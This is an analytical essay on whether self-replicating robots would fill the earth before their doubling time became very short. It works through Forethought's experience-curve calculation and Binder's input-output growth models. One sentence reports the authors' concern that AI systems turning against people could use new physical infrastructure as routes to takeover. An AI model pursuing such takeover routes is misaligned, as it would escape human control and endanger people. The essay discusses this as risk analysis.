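# Would the earth run out of room for robots before robots could double in number very fast?

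## The question and the ideas behind it

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating growth in physical production that would begin once machines could build more machines without human labour. Today a manufacturer who doubles the number of machines must also find people to run them. If robots ran the machines and built more robots, doubling the number of robots could also double the rate at which new ones were built. And since manufacturers usually get better at making something the more of it they make, each doubling could take less time than the last. But the earth can keep only so many robots running. If they reached that limit while their number still took a year or so to double, growth would stop before it became very fast.

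Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar raised the objection that the earth might run out of room first against their own argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Their short calculation found that robots would be doubling very fast before they ran out of room. The answer depends on how many more times the robots could double before they filled the earth, and on how much improvement each doubling brings. Slow improvement can add up to very fast growth if there is room for many doublings, but if there is room for only a few, improvement has to be fast. Forethought notes that an explosion that began with many robots already on earth would therefore have a lower top speed.

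### What has to double

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for instance by monitoring their work through phones and sensors and giving advice in real time. They guess that this would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers, making factories autonomous. The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that could build a wide range of structures and could multiply faster because small things take less time to build. Whether robots would run out of room before they could double very fast matters most from the second stage on, because machines then begin to reproduce without people.

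The word "robot" is a little misleading here. Forethought expects a whole array of machines, spread over many factories, to copy itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. No single machine would copy itself, so a humanoid that assembles its own twin is a convenient thought experiment rather than the expected case. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes the workforce as robotic arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), which opens his more technical series on the subject, describes how industries depend on one another's products. Making steel takes iron ore, coal and electricity. Making machinery takes steel, electronics and plastics, and building a new factory takes concrete,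 steel and machinery.

The *robot doubling time* is the time it takes for the number of robots to double together with the machines and factories they need. Doubling all of these is much harder than doubling humanoid robots alone. If robots became cheap quickly but power stations did not, power stations would limit the growth rate, and a calculation that counted only robots would give too short a doubling time.

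### Doubling times and ceilings

A stock of 1,000 robots that doubles every year grows to 2,000 after one year and about a million after ten. If it doubled every month, it would pass four million within a year. For comparison, the world's robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought, and countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years.

Quantities that grow by doubling are easier to handle in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings. Growth from a thousand robots to a million is three orders of magnitude, or about ten doublings (ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024).

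The ceiling has a name from population biology. The *carrying capacity* of an environment is the largest population it can sustain, and people who manage livestock have long used the term for the number of animals a pasture can feed. The standard equation goes back to the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst, who published it in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population, r is the rate at which it would grow with unlimited resources, and K is the carrying capacity. Suppose a pasture can feed 1,000 sheep. A flock of 10 grows at 99% of its full rate, a flock of 500 grows at 50%, and a flock of 1,000 does not grow.

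In Verhulst's equation, r, the growth rate without crowding, is constant. Bacteria that divide twice an hour would cover the earth if nothing stopped them, but they would divide no faster at the end than at the start. Robots could differ because their makers learn, in which case r would rise as the number of robots, N, rises. The sceptic questions how far r could rise before N reached K, the most robots the earth can hold, and growth stopped.

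K is not fixed either. Synthetic fertiliser let the same farmland feed more people, and halving the power each robot uses would double the number of robots that a given energy supply could support. Forethought treats sunlight as the limiting resource. If an estimate of K is off by a factor of two, that adds or removes only one doubling.

### How much each doubling helps

For many products, unit cost has fallen by a roughly constant share each time *cumulative production*, the number of units ever made, has doubled. Engineers and economists call this pattern an *experience curve*, or Wright's law, and they call the constant share the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 20%, a machine that costs $100 would cost $80 after one doubling of cumulative production, $64 after two, about $51 after three and about $41 after four.

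Progress along the curve depends on the total number ever made, so new products move along it quickly. A firm that has built 1,000 machines needs to build only 1,000 more to double its total, while an industry that has built a billion needs to build another billion.

The same information fits into one number, b, which is how many times cumulative production must double before the cost halves. If the learning rate is L, each doubling multiplies cost by 1 − L, and b is the number of such steps that reach one half:

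b = log(1/2) / log(1 − L)

A learning rate of 20% gives a b of about 3.1, which fits the machine above, whose cost fell below $50 just after the third doubling. A rate of 10% gives 6.6 and a rate of 50% gives exactly 1, so a lower b means faster improvement. The same b applies to factors of ten. With a b of 3, production must grow by three orders of magnitude for cost to fall by one.

If a robot takes half as much effort to make, the same stock of machines can make twice as many in the same time, so the stock doubles in half the time. Forethought reasons this way, and it seems fair as a first approximation. The reasoning is weaker where the delay comes from waiting rather than effort. For example, a factory that takes less effort to build but still takes a year to finish does not help the stock double in a month.

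If we accept that step, the final doubling time is T/G^(1/b), where T is the time the first doubling takes and G is the factor by which production then grows. The table uses this formula with two invented amounts of room and a first doubling time of one year, which is roughly what both Forethought and Binder estimate for present production methods.

| Learning rate | b | Doubling time after thousandfold growth | Doubling time after millionfold growth |
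|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 6.6 | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 3.1 | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| 30% | 1.9 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 50% | 1.0 | 9 hours | 30 seconds |

The table supports either side of the dispute, depending on the assumptions. Someone who thinks the earth has room for a thousandfold increase, and expects robots to improve at 10% per doubling, should agree with the sceptic that weekly doublings are out of reach. With room for a millionfold increase and a learning rate of 20%, robots reach weekly doublings easily. The formula is unreliable in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. No factory copies itself in thirty seconds, whatever the experience curve implies, because machines take some minimum time to build and to gather the energy for their own construction. So the sceptic can also argue that a minimum doubling time, rather than a limit on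 the number of robots, stops the acceleration.

The table also leaves out the effect of crowding before the robots reach the carrying capacity. If crowding slows growth as in Verhulst's equation, growth is fastest when the robots have filled a share 1/(b + 1) of the carrying capacity, which is about a quarter for a b of 3.1. The shortest doubling time is then roughly twice what the table gives, a small change compared with the differences between the rows.

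When doubling time falls in step with cost, a learning rate of 20% makes each doubling take 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9.6 and the third 7.7. However many doublings there are, the total time never exceeds five years. The first thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years, and the second less than six months. Such growth must soon reach some limit, so the sceptic is right that one exists. The open question is how fast robots would be doubling when they reached it.

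All of this assumes that b is a constant that can be estimated from past industries. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong doubted this, suggesting that superintelligent designers would learn more from each doubling than human engineers have. If so, estimates of the acceleration based on historical data would be too low.

### What counts as very fast, and why it matters

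"Very fast" could mean a doubling time of a month, a week or a day, and the answer may depend on which. Production grows a thousandfold in ten doublings, which would take ten months, ten weeks or ten days. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times can't get much shorter than days or weeks, by analogy with fast-breeding animals. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that the shortest doubling time for a solar power system that must supply the energy for its own construction is between ten days and a month.

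Even if sceptics are right that robots would run out of room before they could double very fast, an economy that doubled every year until it reached that limit would still grow about thirty times faster than economies have in recent decades.

People who ask how fast robots could multiply are mostly concerned with power. Military strength depends on industrial capacity, and Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. If output doubled every month, a two-month head start would give the same advantage, and if it doubled every week, two weeks would be enough. A lead is even more valuable if growth accelerates. Two countries growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that if growth speeds up with size,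 the larger economy grows faster and the gap widens, so the leader could end up with nearly all of world output without attacking anyone.

Davidson, who wrote that piece, does not think this would happen by default. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a leader would probably have to start with more than half of world output. It would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which he suspects would be very hard. But a country may not need to make a rival's economy irrelevant to shift the balance of power. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's output could bring a thirty-year technological lead, and with it military dominance.

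Faster growth also leaves everyone else less time to respond. If a government needs a year to pass a law, the number of robots will double once in that time if it doubles yearly, and twelve times if it doubles monthly. Davidson and Hadshar add that if AI systems were to turn against people, many of the routes to taking over would depend on new physical infrastructure, so faster growth would make those routes available sooner.

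Rapid industrial growth would also speed up AI progress, because more factories and power stations would produce more chips and more electricity to run them. Some kinds of research need physical equipment for their experiments, so they might not accelerate until industry does.

The sceptic's argument is about how fast it is technically possible for robots to double, given the room on earth and the rate at which their makers learn, not whether people would allow it. People might choose not to automate physical work fully, or might regulate it so heavily that it proceeds very slowly. Davidson and Hadshar allow for such choices but set them aside when they estimate the maximum speed. Binder thinks a general refusal would be hard to sustain, since a single permissive country could collect the profits. But that is a claim about politics, and he cannot support it with the input-output tables (national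 accounts of what each industry buys from every other) on which he bases his growth rates. The person who reposted an interview with him, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar complaint that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

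## The 2025 calculation, step by step

Forethought's calculation takes up about a page at the end of an appendix. It has three steps:

1. With current physical technology, and plenty of AI labour to direct it, robots would take about one year to double. Forethought bases this mainly on how much US factories produce in a year compared with what their buildings and equipment are worth.
2. Manufacturers have so far made fewer than 100,000 (10^5) humanoid robots. The earth could run about 10^14 of them if they took 5% of the sunlight that reaches it and each used as much power as a human body. Production can therefore grow by nine orders of magnitude.
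3. Production has to grow by one to five orders of magnitude for the doubling time to fall by one. This ratio is b, and the range comes from cost records in other industries.

The doubling time then falls by 9/b orders of magnitude. If b is 5, that is 1.8, which Forethought rounds to 2, so the doubling time falls to a hundredth of a year, or "a few days". If b is 3, it falls by three orders of magnitude, to "a few hours", and if b is 1, it falls by nine, to "less than a second".

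Forethought expects other limits to stop the acceleration once the doubling time reaches days or weeks, so the shorter figures are not forecasts. It concludes only that robots could double that fast before they filled the earth.

The next table repeats the division without rounding and adds a row that Forethought did not calculate.

| b | Learning rate | Forethought's result | Result without rounding |
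|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | less than a second | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 21% | a few hours | 8.8 hours |
| 5 | 13% | a few days | 5.8 days |
| 10 | 7% | none | 46 days |

The last row belongs there because Forethought's table of industries gives ranges of up to 10 for chemicals, energy and agriculture. Forethought chooses 1 to 5 as the likely range for robots and gives no reason for leaving out the slower values above 5. With a b of 10, robots would fill the earth while still taking a month and a half to double. That is very fast by today's standards, but slower than any of the three targets that "very fast" might mean (a month, a week or a day).

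The main text also differs from the appendix. In the main text, Forethought says the calculation gives doubling times of "less than a day" before the robots reach the ceiling. That is right if b is 3 or 1, but if b is 5, Forethought's own conservative case, the doubling time is several days with or without the rounding. The appendix's numbers instead support its claim of days or weeks.

### The formula

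Forethought does not write out a formula, but its steps amount to the one given earlier for the final doubling time. Let N be the number of robots, N0 the number at the start and T0 the first doubling time. Cost is proportional to N^(−1/b), because b doublings multiply N by 2^b and halve the cost. The doubling time at any point is then

T = T0 × (N/N0)^(−1/b)

Setting N equal to K, the carrying capacity, gives the doubling time at the moment the robots run out of room.

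N stands for both the number of robots ever made, which the experience curve depends on, and the number running at once, which the ceiling limits. The two numbers differ because robots wear out. But if the population doubles several times within one robot's lifetime, most robots are new and most of those ever made are still working, so using one number for both seems harmless until growth stops.

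The formula also gives the effect of starting closer to the ceiling, which Forethought warns about in a footnote. Starting the explosion with ten million robots instead of 100,000 leaves seven orders of magnitude of growth. The final doubling time then rises from 8.8 hours to 1.7 days if b is 3, and from 5.8 days to about two weeks if b is 5.

This holds only if ten million robots would still need a year to double. If their makers had instead learned as much from building them as the experience curve implies, then with a b of 3 the explosion would begin with a doubling time of 79 days and end at 8.8 hours, as before. Starting with more robots lowers the top speed only to the extent that makers learned less from building them than the curve implies.

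### When the sceptic is right

The sceptic claims that robots would fill the earth before their doubling time fell to some target, T*. Rearranging the formula shows when that is true (this test and the figures below are again arithmetic on Forethought's inputs, and do not appear in its note). To bring the doubling time down from T0 to T*, the number of robots has to grow by a factor of (T0/T*)^b. So the ceiling comes first if

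K/N0 < (T0/T*)^b

The left side is the room available, and the right side is the room needed to reach the target. The table gives the right side in orders of magnitude, assuming the first doubling takes one year.

| Target doubling time | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| A week | 1.7 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| A day | 2.6 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 25.6 |

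Forethought allows nine orders of magnitude, so the sceptic is right wherever the entry is above nine. With that much room, robots reach monthly doublings if b is below about 8.3, weekly doublings if below about 5.2, and daily doublings if below about 3.5.

With a b of 3, weekly doublings begin after 140,000-fold growth, when there are about 14 billion robots. A sceptic who accepts that b has to argue that the earth cannot run 14 billion robots. That is hard to argue, because the earth already feeds some eight billion people, whose bodies each use about as much power as one of Forethought's robots. With a b of 5, weekly doublings begin at about 39 trillion robots, which is nearly two fifths of Forethought's ceiling, so a ceiling about a third as high as Forethought's would rule them out. With a b of 10, even monthly doublings would take sixty times as many robots as Forethought's ceiling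 allows.

### Which inputs matter

The final doubling time is surprisingly insensitive to errors in the ceiling. If the earth can run only a tenth as many robots as Forethought estimates, the final doubling time is 2.2 times longer with a b of 3, and 1.6 times longer with a b of 5. Raising b from 3 to 5 makes it 16 times longer. With b kept at 3, the ceiling estimate of 10^14 would have to be about 4,000 times too high to have the same effect. The starting number of robots matters exactly as much as the ceiling, since only the ratio of the two enters the formula.

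The physical estimates do matter when the result is close to a threshold of interest, such as a doubling time of one week. With a b of 5, the final doubling time is 5.8 days, so a ceiling three times lower is enough to push it above a week.

In the conservative case, however, no ceiling is high enough to allow doubling in "less than a day". With a b of 5, daily doublings begin at 6.5 × 10^17 robots. At 100 watts each, they would use more than 300 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the earth. For robots to double that fast, either b has to be lower or they have to run on much less power than people do.

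The final doubling time is proportional to the first, so tripling the first also triples the final one. Forethought is inconsistent about the first doubling time. It uses one year in the calculation, but the part of the appendix that estimates this input concludes that it is "a few years". With three years, the final doubling time would be 26 hours in the middle case, where b is 3, which is slightly too slow for daily doublings. It would be 17 days for a b of 5.

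If superintelligent designers learned ten times as much from each robot as human engineers do, the effect in the formula would be the same as having ten times as much room. With a b of 3, the final doubling time would be 2.2 times shorter. To make a difference as large as those between the rows of the first table, they would have to change b itself, so that cost fell by a larger share with every doubling.

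### How long growth would last

The same assumptions give the time from the start to the ceiling, which Forethought does not calculate. A population with doubling time T grows at the rate

dN/dt = (ln 2 / T) × N

Substituting the formula for T and integrating from N0 to K gives

t = (b × T0 / ln 2) × (1 − (K/N0)^(−1/b))

With nine orders of magnitude of room, the last bracket is close to 1 unless b is large, so the time is about 1.44 × b × T0. That is 4.3 years for a b of 3 and 7.2 years for a b of 5. With a b of 10 the bracket is 0.87 and the time is about twelve and a half years. (The five-year limit given earlier for a learning rate of 20% is slightly longer than this formula implies, because there the doubling time changed only at the end of each doubling.)

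Most of this time passes while growth is still fairly slow. With a b of 3, the first tenfold increase takes 2.3 of the 4.3 years, and the last thousandfold increase takes two weeks. The remaining growth never takes longer than 1.44 × b times the current doubling time. Once robots are doubling every week with a b of 3, they would fill the earth in about a month, after growing about 7,000-fold in number.

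With a b of 5, the robots multiply much less during this stage. Weekly doublings begin so close to the ceiling that the number of robots can grow only 2.6-fold, which takes about nine days. Forethought's conservative case does reach weekly doublings, but it has room for little more than one. If the question is what very fast growth would let someone build, this is close to failing.

### Slowing down before the ceiling

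So far, as in Forethought's calculation, the robots have grown at full speed until the moment they ran out of room. Multiplying the growth rate by Verhulst's factor, 1 − N/K, gives

growth rate = (ln 2 / T0) × (N/N0)^(1/b) × (1 − N/K)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak mentioned earlier, at N = K/(b + 1). With b = 3, the shortest doubling time becomes 19 hours instead of 8.8 hours, and with b = 5, it becomes 10 days instead of 5.8 days.

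This lowers the value that b must be below from 5.2 to about 4.6 for weekly doublings, and from 3.5 to about 3.1 for daily doublings. Forethought's conservative case no longer reaches weekly doublings, and its middle case only just reaches daily ones.

Robots might not crowd each other in quite this way. Verhulst's factor slows growth by a quarter when the earth is only a quarter full. If solar panels worked equally well everywhere, the first robots would hardly hinder later ones, and growth might continue at nearly full speed until suitable land ran out. If builders took the best sites first, growth would slow earlier. The true figure for a b of 5 is probably between six and ten days, so it could be more or less than a week.

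### Everything that is not a robot

Forethought's one caveat, which it calls a big uncertainty, is that the three steps leave out factories, machines and infrastructure. Any of these could hold back growth if it improved more slowly than robots and had no substitute.

How much could it matter? Suppose that nine tenths of the effort of doubling the whole stock goes into robots and other things with a b of 3, and one tenth goes into something with a b of 10. After nine orders of magnitude of growth, the effort for the first part has fallen a thousandfold and the effort for the second only eightfold. The doubling time is then 4.9 days instead of 8.8 hours, and more than nine tenths of the remaining effort goes into the part that started as a tenth. If the two parts start out equal, the doubling time is 23 days. (The shares are invented, and Forethought does no calculation of this kind.)

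Real production accounts suggest that the starting share of robots is small. Binder finds that the robots and computer chips needed to automate production would be only a small fraction of total output, and that making them ten times as expensive would barely change the growth rate. He uses this to show that costly robots would not prevent rapid growth. But if robots are a small part of what has to double, making them ten times cheaper would not speed up growth much either. The experience curve for humanoid robots is then almost irrelevant, and the b that matters is the one for machine tools, steel and power stations.

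*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* defines an industry's payback time as the time its equipment would need to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. No economy can grow faster than the industry with the longest payback time allows. In Binder's model of current technology, energy industries have the longest payback times. Yet when he makes energy free, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then set the limit, so the whole economy can speed up by a large factor only if nearly every part of it does.

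This seems to me the most serious problem with the three steps, because it affects two inputs. Older industries may have a higher b than robots, and they have already made far more of their products, so they have fewer doublings ahead.

### Does halving the cost double the growth rate?

The formula assumes that robots double in half the time if they take half as much effort to make. But the data used to estimate b mostly record what a product cost in money, and there are several ways that cost can change without a proportional change in the speed of copying.

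One is the wait while factories are built. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* notes that most factories take one to two years to build, and that the fastest large ones take about six months. Materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing during that time. At today's interest rates, a two-year wait adds only about 10% to the cost of the equipment. But in an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have more than doubled in those two years. The faster the economy grows, the more output is lost by waiting, which in turn slows growth.

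A simple model shows how strong this effect can be (the model is not Binder's own, though it treats waiting as he does). Let r0 be the growth rate without delay and L the average time between committing materials to a new machine and putting it to work. The growth rate r then satisfies

r = r0 × e^(−rL)

Suppose L stays at one month, which is shorter than the two to three months that Binder expects for buildings put up by robot crews. The doubling time of 8.8 hours then becomes about a week, because the stock grows nineteenfold during the month and each new machine has to come from the output of a stock one nineteenth the current size. The doubling time of 5.8 days becomes 18 days, and that of 0.03 seconds becomes a day and a half. A fixed delay thus removes most of the difference between a b of 3 and a b of 1.

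If builders also learned to shorten delays, and delays fell as fast as costs, the results of the original calculation would be almost unchanged. That may happen, but it is a separate assumption. Price records can't confirm it, because the price of a solar panel can fall to a tenth of what it was without the factory taking a tenth as long to build.

Accounting creates another gap. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over many years. Forethought makes this point when it estimates the first doubling time. If owners now spread the cost over ten years, and robots doubled every year, the charge per robot would be ten times higher. At weekly doublings, by the same arithmetic, it would be about 520 times higher than today, unless factories had also become cheaper. The third step leaves this out, so it misses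 the possibility that a product could become much cheaper while its factory stayed almost as hard to copy.

Wages also matter, because Forethought puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If a manufacturer moves to a country with lower wages, the product gets cheaper, but robots would not copy it any faster, since they draw no wages. Reducing the hours of work needed would speed up copying, because a robot would otherwise have to work those hours, but only a little if robot labour is nearly free. If half of each proportional fall in cost came from cheaper labour, a measured b of 3 would correspond to a b of 6 for the speed of copying, and robots would reach the ceiling with a doubling time of 12 days instead of 8.8 hours.

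Some evidence supports this worry. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder reports that US production accounts from earlier decades imply faster growth under full automation than recent ones do. The formula implies the opposite, since manufacturers had decades more experience by the time of the recent accounts. The discrepancy is probably because firms paying human wages cut their costs partly by replacing workers with equipment, which made goods cheaper but left more equipment to copy. Binder also expects somewhat faster growth from Chinese methods, because China's economy uses more labour.

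With labour nearly free and growth very valuable, robot builders would try to save equipment and time, which few past manufacturers had reason to put first. Binder argues that current production methods therefore suit a robot economy badly, and that such an economy would grow considerably faster if its methods could change. The past may therefore understate how quickly robot builders could learn to copy their factories. But engineers may also have worked less on saving time because time is harder to save, and price data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

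## Production accounts and robot counts: the starting point

Forethought estimates that robots would at first take about a year to double in number. Nobody has seen an industrial system copy itself without human labour, so the estimate has to come from accounts of what today's factories produce and what those factories are worth. People do count robots, but the starting number depends on which machines one includes, and that choice changes the answer more than any likely error in the first doubling time.

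### What factories produce and what they are worth

Forethought's preferred method compares the value that US manufacturers add in a year with the value of their physical capital (buildings and equipment). Value added is what a firm earns from sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year can produce a copy of itself in a year if all of that value takes the form of new buildings and equipment.

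According to Forethought, US manufacturers added $2.6bn of value in 2022 using $5.4bn of capital, so at that rate they would take about two years to produce a copy of that capital. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that compiles the national accounts. The "bn" must be a mistake for trillions, because $2.6 billion would be only about $8 for each American, but the mistake doesn't change the ratio.

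Even if the method's assumptions are right, a doubling time of two years is slightly too long, because a new factory can start producing before the whole stock has doubled. If all new capital started producing immediately, the stock would double in about 17 months, ignoring wear.

Forethought adjusts the two-year doubling time. Factories often take more than a year to build, and robots would have to do the work that people do now. But automated factories could run day and night, which Forethought expects to outweigh the cost of the robots. The largest adjustment is for management by superhuman AI, which Forethought thinks might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to "roughly 1 year or less". That factor is a guess, and without it the accounts support a doubling time of between one and a half and two years.

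The method also leaves out suppliers. Manufacturers buy electricity, ore and transport from firms that own power stations, mines and railways, which must also double. The ratio for manufacturing is right for the whole system only if suppliers need about as much capital per dollar of value as manufacturers do, but power companies need far more.

### How soon a robot could pay for itself

The second method is based on hypothetical humanoid robots that can do any manual job, cost what humanoids cost today, and take directions from an unlimited supply of AI systems. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could work three times as many hours and get twice as much done per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. At $100,000, a robot would pay for itself in five months.

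Forethought then lengthens this doubling time for two reasons. First, doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all. Second, today's robot price includes only a small charge for the factory, as the previous section explained, but when the robot population doubles quickly, new factories must be paid for almost at once.

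The effect of the factory charge depends on its share of the robot's price, which Forethought does not estimate. Suppose owners now spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the charge is a fifth of the robot's price, the doubling time would be about 13 months. Even if the charge were the entire price, the doubling time would be only two years. So Forethought's corrected range of one to two years is still reasonable. Forethought then shortens the range to about a year or less, because half of the cost of building a robot may be for human thinking that AI could do at almost no cost.

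Forethought gives this method less weight than the first, which seems right. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* similarly estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Yet in the same work Binder finds that the whole economy would take about a year to double. The robot pays for itself so quickly because it takes a job in an existing factory, at a wage that is high because workers are scarce. Once robots were plentiful, another one would earn little until someone had built it a workplace. The payback time therefore measures how profitable the first robots would be, and investors might well spend heavily on them, but it is a poor guide to how fast the whole system could grow.

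Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, as does Forethought's summary of its argument. In its appendix, Forethought gives a "few years" instead, just after noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. The other reasons in the appendix favour a shorter time, so the "few years" looks more like caution than a third estimate.

### Binder's growth rates

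Binder models the suppliers directly, starting with the US input-output tables, which cover 398 industries. He adds data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then replaces human workers with robots and computing, puts all output back into production, and looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. Every industry in the mix has to grow at the same rate, because if one such as steel grew more slowly, it would soon hold back the rest. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum growth rate.

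In symbols, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A gives the materials and services that each dollar of output uses up, D gives the equipment that wears out, and B gives the equipment needed in the first place. The growth rate g is as high as it can be when nothing is left over. For a single industry, the equation is easy to solve. If a dollar of yearly output uses 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and needs 60 cents of equipment to produce, 45 cents are left for new equipment. The industry can grow at 0.45/0.60, or 0.75 a year, and it doubles in 11 months. (These numbers are invented. To turn a growth rate into a doubling time in years, divide 0.69 by it.)

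Binder adds the obstacles one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times for three ways of running the machines. He expects a robot economy's doubling time to fall between those in the last two columns, since robots don't need shifts but machines still need maintenance.

| What the model includes | Today's hours | Staffed around the clock | Running every hour of the week |
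|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 3 years | 26 months | 15 months |

The robots make little difference, as the previous section noted. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction accounts for 19.5%. Machinery accounts for 17.1%, up from 1.1% in today's economy.

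Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubted that computing could be so minor. One commented that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of doubling everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, so an economy can make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. The commenter doubted that money could speed up such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might hold growth back at the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder conceded that one of his larger sectors could hide a bottleneck. An input-output table cannot show whether such a bottleneck exists, because it records a machine that only one firm knows how to make in the same way as any other purchase of the same price.

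Energy makes a much bigger difference. The third row of the table doubles the capital that mining needs to account for both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, but that increase may be too small. When Binder models an economy that runs entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, growth with machines staffed around the clock falls from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, which means a doubling time of 18 months before any delays. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little, and Binder agreed.

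A later run of the model, which also leaves out offices and other things only human workers need, shows the same contrast. The maximum growth rate mentioned earlier, 1.15 a year with today's energy mix, falls to 0.48 with solar electricity, so the doubling time rises from about seven months to 17. The solar figure fits the question better because Forethought's ceiling assumes robots run on sunlight. An economy could start on fossil fuels and switch later, but Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. If the first doubling takes 17 months, Forethought's conservative case ends with a doubling time of 8.4 days instead of 5.8, so it no longer reaches weekly doublings.

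Binder and Forethought agree on roughly a year, but their estimates are not fully independent, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Forethought credits Binder and another researcher, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting its first method. Binder built on Arnscheidt's earlier work and thanks Davidson for comments. Both also rely on accounts from the same US agency, though Binder repeated the calculation for other rich countries and got similar results. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), who describes himself as an engineer, had separately estimated that a machine shop with human staff could duplicate its own equipment in about a year. He calls his analysis much cruder than Binder's, but it uses a different approach.

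### Choosing methods for a robot economy

All these rates assume that robots use today's production methods. In Part 3 of the series, Binder estimates how much faster growth could be if robots used methods that people have already tried but that suit robots better.

The change Binder trusts most is removing what only humans need, such as office blocks, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Combined with the shortest delays he thinks AI could achieve, this gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling every nine and a half months. Better management would help a little. In a typical manufacturing industry, the best tenth of plants produce about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, but Binder thinks AI could remove only a third of the variation between plants.

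Equipment could also be made less durable so that it takes less material to build. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because by the end of its life the economy will have grown a billionfold and the machine's output will hardly matter. Binder puts the cost of robot labour at about 8% of today's wages, so it would also make sense to use more robot workers and fewer machines. With all four changes, growth reaches 1.28 a year and the doubling time falls to six and a half months.

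Old production methods would help too. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment for each ton of steel, which is an advantage if labour is nearly free. For each of 97 comparable products, Binder's model uses the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. His central estimate for all of this is a growth rate between one and two a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He is less sure of the upper end, partly because most machines, unlike a ton of aluminium, are not the same product in 2017 as in 1947.

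The evidence therefore supports a first doubling time of about four months to a year and a half, if nearly all output goes back into production. Forethought's figure of one year is a reasonable one to use.

### Getting from today's economy to the fastest mix

The first doubling would take longer than this because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries. It makes many consumer goods but few machine tools, which are needed to build more machine tools. Binder modelled the transition with 71 industries and found that electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. Generation would expand slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and takes a lot of capital to expand.

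The four years include delays and some consumption. If machines ran around the clock, new plants worked immediately and people consumed no more than they do now, electricity would still take about 2.4 years to double. Saving more does not help much at first, because once people reinvest around 70% of output, the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings for their parts would save a few months at most, since most of the surplus is housing that people live in.

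This delays very fast growth but has little effect on the eventual growth rate. After two or three doublings the economy has almost reached the fastest-growing mix, and the growth rates in the table apply from then on.

In Binder's model, robots also grow much faster than the rest of industry during the transition. Their number rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity generation doubles about once. Growth from 100,000 robots to 30 million is about eight doublings. Robots can multiply this quickly because at first they draw on the existing industrial base. Forethought notes that manufacturers could divert existing capital to making robots until it ran out.

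### How much output goes back into production

Today people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces. If that continued, only a fifth would go back into production, and growth would be at least five times slower than the maximum. It would be slower still because part of that fifth would only replace worn-out equipment. A first doubling that would have taken one year would take five years or more. With room to grow by nine orders of magnitude, the final doubling time would be nearly two days if b is 3, and about a month if b is 5.

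Binder thinks reinvestment is low today because workers are scarce. When robots can staff new factories, the return on building them is much higher, and owners have more reason to save. Standard models of saving, with the usual estimates of people's willingness to delay consumption, imply that people would reinvest between half and nearly all of output. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Binder adds that the reinvested share could be lower if people expected a catastrophe and saw little point in saving.

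Competition would push up the share of output that is reinvested. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the example of two countries that start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

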